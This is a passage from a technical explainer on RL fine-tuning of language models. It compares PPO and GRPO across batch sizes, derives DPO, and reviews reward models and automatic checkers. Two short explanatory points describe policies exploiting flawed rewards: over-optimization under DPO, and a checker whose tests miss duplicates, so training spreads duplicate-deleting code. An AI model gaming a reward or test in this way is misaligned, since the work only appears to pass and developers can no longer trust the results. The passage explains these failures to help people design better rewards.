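| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

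On math tasks, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. On terminal tasks, its lead reached 5.9 points with 512 responses per update. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that gave the final reward more weight. GRPO also beat the version with $\alpha$ at 0.1, as the theory predicts, because a larger batch can't correct errors in PPO's value predictions.

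The control tasks show the effect of episode length more clearly, because the researchers could vary length alone. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200 actions. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with either larger $\alpha$ was still ahead at 65,536, the largest batch size they tried. A large batch therefore does not guarantee that GRPO will match PPO on long tasks.

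Larger batches take more compute, so the researchers also compared the methods by estimated GPU time. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored about the same as GRPO with 512, but used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of value pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Counting all of it toward this run would bring the total to about 141 hours, or 41% of GRPO's.

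With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO and used 18 to 29% less compute. GRPO and PPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5 also had their highest-scoring terminal runs at this setting. The value network greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a moderate score, but it didn't clearly raise the best score.

There are several reasons to treat the exact numbers cautiously:

- Each language task used only one starting model, and the researchers didn't vary the size of the value network.
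- Each terminal result comes from one training run. The stated errors cover repeated tests of the finished policy, so a 5.9-point lead could partly reflect a lucky run.
- The value networks received information hidden from the policy, which was a reference solution in math and the grading tests in terminal tasks. In math, removing it changed the test average by no more than 0.3 points. The researchers didn't report the same check for terminal tasks.
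- The language-model runs had no KL penalty and no reward model.

RLHF should favor group baselines, because they cancel the offsets in learned rewards and because responses are often short. Ahmadian and colleagues' results with batches of 512 summaries fit this expectation. But nobody in these studies varied the batch size with a reward learned from people, so the batch size at which the methods perform equally well in RLHF is unknown.

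### What developers use

Open projects have mostly moved to group baselines. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists GRPO for Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, Mini-R1 and DeepScaleR, among others. TinyZero used PPO, and Yuan and colleagues used their own version of PPO with an improved value network. These projects based their rewards on correct answers, format or length, so the survey is more about training for reasoning than about RLHF.

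Two papers from 2026 report that value networks have fallen out of favor. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely abandoned them since *DeepSeek-R1*, citing memory use, simpler code and unreliable predictions. Shan and colleagues report that PPO-style methods have become less popular because accurate value networks are difficult and expensive to train. Both papers argue that value networks are still useful in some settings. The trend is weak evidence against value networks, since many projects chose GRPO before anyone had compared the methods across batch sizes.

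### Choosing for a particular project

The table gives a starting point for each kind of project. Its batch sizes come from a few models and can shift with the task. Its recommendations to use a value network apply to a pretrained one with a $\lambda$ that gives the final reward substantial weight, since the older defaults lose much of the benefit.

| Reward | Response length | Responses per update | Cost of sampling | Suggested choice | Basis |
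|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | Short, up to about 100 tokens | About 500 | Low | RLOO with two to four responses per prompt | Ahmadian and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge |
| Learned from people | Short | About 500, one per prompt | Moderate | REINFORCE with a moving average, or a value network with λ at 1 | Nearly equal in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests |
| Learned from people | Thousands of tokens | Any | Any | Test both at the planned batch size | No direct comparison |
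| Checker | Up to about 4,000 tokens | 64 or fewer | Any | Value network | Ahead by 1 to 3 points in math |
| Checker | Up to about 4,000 tokens | About 256 | Any | Either; the value network led by 0.8 points | Math runs |
| Checker | Up to about 4,000 tokens | 1,000 or more | Low | Group baseline | Equal scores with less compute |
| Checker | Many turns, tens of thousands of tokens | About 500 or fewer | High | Value network | Ahead by up to 5.9 points, one run per setting |
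| Checker | Many turns, tens of thousands of tokens | About 2,000 | Affordable | Group baseline | Equal scores with 18 to 29% less compute |

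## Replacing the separate reward model

A group baseline removes the value network but still needs a score for every response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also removes the reward model and trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. Other projects still score responses separately but replace the scalar reward model with a language model that writes out its judgment or a program that checks the answer.

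### Turning the policy into a reward model

In the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty, the reward equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But a comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss and replaced $\pi^*$ with the policy they were training:

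$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so under the policy's implied reward, the probability that a labeler makes this choice is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.574) = 0.043. If the margin were −0.3, the weight would be 0.057. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

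Researchers call $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward. It lacks the arbitrary per-prompt offset of a separate reward model, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. In an earlier example, two responses were equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards were 1 and 0, and $\beta$ was 0.5. At the optimum, their implicit rewards are 0.283 and −0.717. Both are lower than the original rewards by $\beta \log Z(x) = 0.717$, so the gap is still 1.

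DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it generates no text during training. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take 126 GB, compared with 252 GB for the usual four networks. Since the responses never change, the program can compute the reference log-probabilities in advance and then unload the reference policy.

The loss depends on the margin alone. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −1, although the policy has made the preferred response 20 times less likely. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues explain why the probabilities of preferred responses often fall. Averaged over the reference policy's own samples, the log-ratio is

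$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is never positive. If the reference gives two responses 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the average is −0.087. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble its samples and their average log-ratio falls as the policy moves away. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some that no labeler has compared.

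### The same identity at every token

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and *From r to Q* works out what each one means at the optimum. Let $u_t$ be the reward without the KL penalty, so it is zero until the last token and $R(x,y)$ there. The action value $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the best expected return after choosing token $a_t$, leaving out the penalty on that token:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = u_t + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

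The optimal policy and the optimal state value are then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

(Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $Q^*$, which changes the notation but not the result.) Taking logarithms gives

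$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = u_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The scaled log-ratio of a token is therefore its advantage before the penalty. Over a whole response, these advantages sum to $R(x,y) - V^*(s_0)$, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the optimal value at the prompt.

In the Australian example, suppose the reference policy writes "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal value before the city name is $\log(0.7e + 0.3e^{-1}) = 0.700$, and the optimal policy writes "Canberra" with probability 0.945. Each city's log-ratio is its reward minus this value, which gives 1 − 0.700 = 0.300 for "Canberra" and −1 − 0.700 = −1.700 for "Sydney". The opening words have log-ratios of zero.

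These equations hold for a given reward function only when the policy is optimal for it. A policy still in training is optimal for some reward function, but generally not for the one that labelers' preferences reflect. On the first training step, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the formula implies that the value never changes within a response, but the policy's actual value falls from 0.4 to −1 after it writes "Sydney". $V^*$ is also the value of the best policy under the penalty, while PPO needs the value of the current one. The DPO loss depends only on the total for each response, so the division among tokens depends on how the network generalizes.

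There is some evidence that DPO's implicit reward generalizes sensibly. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The altered words stood out in the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. This is a hand-picked example with no measured error rate. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) uses the same kind of log-ratio to score unfinished responses during generation.

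### A value function without a value network

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use a related identity during reinforcement learning. Their value is the expected score alone, without future KL penalties. If each token choice is optimal for that value and a penalty on the current step, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}^*(s_t) = u_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

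where $\mathrm{KL}^*(s_t)$ compares the two next-token distributions. In the example above, the expected score is 0.89 and the KL is 0.19. The left side is 0.30 − 0.19 = 0.11 for "Canberra", which equals 1 − 0.89. Subtracting the KL makes the average over tokens zero, as it should be for an advantage.

VIMPO puts the current policy in place of $\pi^*$. It samples several responses to each prompt and trains on

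$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t \big(\beta \ell_t - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(s_t)\big) - (R - \bar R)\right]^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and the program treats the KL as a constant. A second loss, with a weight of 0.005, is PPO's clipped loss with $\beta \ell_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ as the advantage of each token.

At the start of training the sum is zero, so the gradient of $L_V$ is the ordinary policy gradient with a group baseline, multiplied by $\beta$. Differences between tokens come from the PPO term, which favors tokens whose probability has already risen more than average. Kang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0005. For a correct answer in a group where half are correct, the terms $\ell_t - \mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ would have to total 1,000 nats for the equation to hold. The sum probably stays far from that for most responses, so the implied values are a questionable estimate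 of the chance of success, even if they help training.

VIMPO's implied values helped in the reported runs, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on math with a checker. VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO and 21.1% for the untrained model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the rewards at random and trained for 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. Each figure comes from one training run. The researchers tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients and didn't compare it with PPO, so it isn't yet clear whether the implied values can compete with a good value network. Computing the exact KL also requires both networks' full next-token distributions at every position.

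### DPO and PPO in controlled comparisons

The first results favored DPO. When 6-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons, though Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. For dialogue, however, they couldn't get a public PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they fine-tuned with DPO, so they used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO.

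Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every policy PPO can find by optimizing a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO would never produce. Their example has three responses and one comparison, in which a labeler preferred the first response to the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second response has probability zero, so a policy that writes the first with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.9 minimizes it. PPO's penalty on that policy would be infinite because the reference policy never writes the third response.

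The table gives their main results. The two dialogue tasks use a reward learned from preferences, and the two programming tasks use test cases. Iterative DPO samples new responses from the latest policy, labels them with a reward model or the test cases, and trains again.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, score from a separate reward model (7 billion) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
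| Safe responses (7 billion) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems (34 billion) | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming (34 billion) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO was sensitive to its data. On the safety task, it reached 55.4% when trained from the original model. Fine-tuning on safe responses first raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses raised it to 95.8%. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%, so fresh samples account for part of the gap.

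PPO was sensitive to its settings. With batches of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy to 44.4%. A comparison using the initial settings would have ranked PPO below iterative DPO. Poor tuning of PPO may also explain some of the early results that favored DPO.

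Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

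In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) present a theory that helps explain why neither method always performs better. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and analyze what happens when a network can't represent the function it is supposed to learn.

| | Policy network can represent the optimal policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
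| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | Separate reward model is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good | Depends on the errors of each |

A separate reward model helps when judging a response is easier than writing a good one. It can hurt when the reward model is much weaker than the policy, as it might have been for the largest InstructGPT policy.

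With limited data, a separate reward model can also estimate the reward more accurately than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model trained to find a sparse solution can achieve roughly $(k \log d)/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the two errors are 1,000/$n$ and 69/$n$, ignoring constants. The size of the benefit in practice is uncertain, because human preferences may not be this sparse and ordinary reward models aren't explicitly trained to find sparse solutions.

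Changing DPO's loss function seems to matter little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants under identical conditions, and none beat the original. The ranking of training algorithms changed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the best algorithm in a small pilot run may not be the best for a larger model. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO.

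Some hybrids bring the reward model back without the value network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, which repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Apply the DPO loss to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

If four responses score 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, online DPO trains on the first and last, while a group baseline uses all four. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes among its baselines another hybrid, which trains a separate preference model and fits the policy's implicit reward to that model's outputs by squared error. If the preference model gives a gap of 0.8 and the policy's margin is 0.3, training widens the margin only until it reaches 0.8, whereas the DPO loss on a single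 label keeps increasing it.

A well-tuned PPO run with a separate reward model has usually done somewhat better than DPO on a fixed dataset. DPO is still a reasonable choice when generating text takes a lot of compute or when the comparisons come from a model close to the policy.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO can still over-optimize without a separate reward model, because it generalizes from the same limited comparisons to responses nobody has judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found over-optimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Too large a KL budget therefore reduces quality in these methods too.

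Searching for high-probability responses has a similar effect. At the optimum, maximizing the reward plus the value of the unfinished response is the same as maximizing the policy's log-probability. Beam search approximates this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests of DPO on Reddit summaries, keeping five partial responses raised GPT-4's preference for the policy's summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered their win rate.

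DPO doesn't evaluate the policy's own responses during training, so they can get worse while the loss on the training pairs keeps falling. Developers using DPO therefore need the same human comparisons at increasing KL divergence from the reference policy as developers using PPO do.

### Reward models that write out a judgment

A generative reward model keeps the unembedding layer and produces its score through language. The developer gives it the prompt, the response and instructions for judging. There are several ways to turn its output into the single number that PPO or a group baseline needs:

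- **One token.** The program asks whether the response is good and reads the probability of "yes". This takes one pass, like a scalar reward model.
- **A written score.** The model writes an analysis and ends with a number. If it gives the final number 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the program can use the average, 7.4.
- **Comparisons.** The model says which of two responses is better, and the reward is the share of comparisons a response wins. Four responses form six pairs, or twelve judgments if the program swaps the order to cancel any preference for the first position.
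- **A rubric.** The model checks the response against written criteria. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and third earns 4/6, or 0.67.

Writing an analysis before scoring lets the model use more computation, so it can redo a calculation or check for a missing requirement. A rubric also makes the standard visible, and developers can change it without collecting new comparisons. The rubric still reflects human preferences, because someone chooses its criteria and weights.

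Writing judgments takes time. For a batch of 512 responses, 500-token judgments add 256,000 generated tokens, about nine times as many as the policy needs for 53-token summaries. Averaging four sampled judgments per response halves the random error but quadruples the number of judgment tokens. Averaging can't remove a bias that appears in every judgment, such as a preference for long answers. Coarse scores also produce more groups in which all responses tie, and these groups provide no reward signal when training uses a group baseline.

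Reward models that write out their judgments don't always outperform scalar ones. The leading reward model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is scalar, and the policy that deteriorated in *R-Align* (2026) was trained with a generative reward model. However, written rubrics worked as a reward in Qi and colleagues' PPO runs.

The choice of training algorithm can change which of the judge's criteria a policy improves on. *Debate as Reward* (2026) uses several language-model agents to reward research ideas, and compares PPO with GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. The scores are out of 5.

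| Quality of the ideas | Before training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.77 | 3.56 | 4.14 |
| Feasibility | 4.02 | 4.09 | 3.82 |
| Effectiveness | 4.16 | 4.24 | 4.46 |

GRPO made the ideas more novel but less feasible, and PPO did the reverse. A single average would hide this tradeoff, so it helps to log each criterion separately. We can't tell from the table whether a scalar reward model would have worked as well.

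### Automatic checkers

When a program can verify an answer, developers don't need to train a reward model. For math, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, which requires rules for recognizing equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. For code, the checker runs the code on test cases. Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

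A checker takes no GPU memory, has no arbitrary offset and doesn't become less accurate just because the policy has moved away from some training set. It can also supply a nearly exact reward in math, where Ivison and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model helped most. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the policy's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

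Checkers still make mistakes. If a checker reverses 25% of pass-or-fail rewards at random, correct answers earn 0.75 on average and wrong ones 0.25. The gap shrinks by half, but the average gradient still points in the right direction. Systematic errors are worse. If the tests for a sorting program never include repeated numbers, code that deletes duplicates always passes, and training can make that mistake more common.

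A checker can test only what its author could specify. It can confirm that a proof's final number is right, but not that a student could follow the explanation. People also have preferences about which points a summary should include, whether a reply to an upset person is tactful, and how much detail a question deserves. Developers still need human comparisons for these qualities, whether to train a scalar reward model, run DPO or test a generative judge. A rubric can cover some of these qualities, but someone has to check that its scores agree with people's choices.

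Developers can use a checker for prompts with verifiable answers and a learned reward for the rest. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a response avoids a certain letter. This division suits the leading scalar model in Malik and colleagues' benchmark, which was much weaker on math and precise instructions than on relevance and safety.

Some prompts, such as a request for a correct and friendly explanation, need both a correctness check and a learned reward model. Adding the two scores requires choosing how many points to add for a correct answer. If correctness adds 1 point but the learned scores for responses to one prompt range over 3, a friendly wrong answer can outscore a correct one that is less friendly. Training can avoid this by using the learned score only for responses that pass the check and giving the others a fixed score lower than any the reward model gives for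 that prompt.
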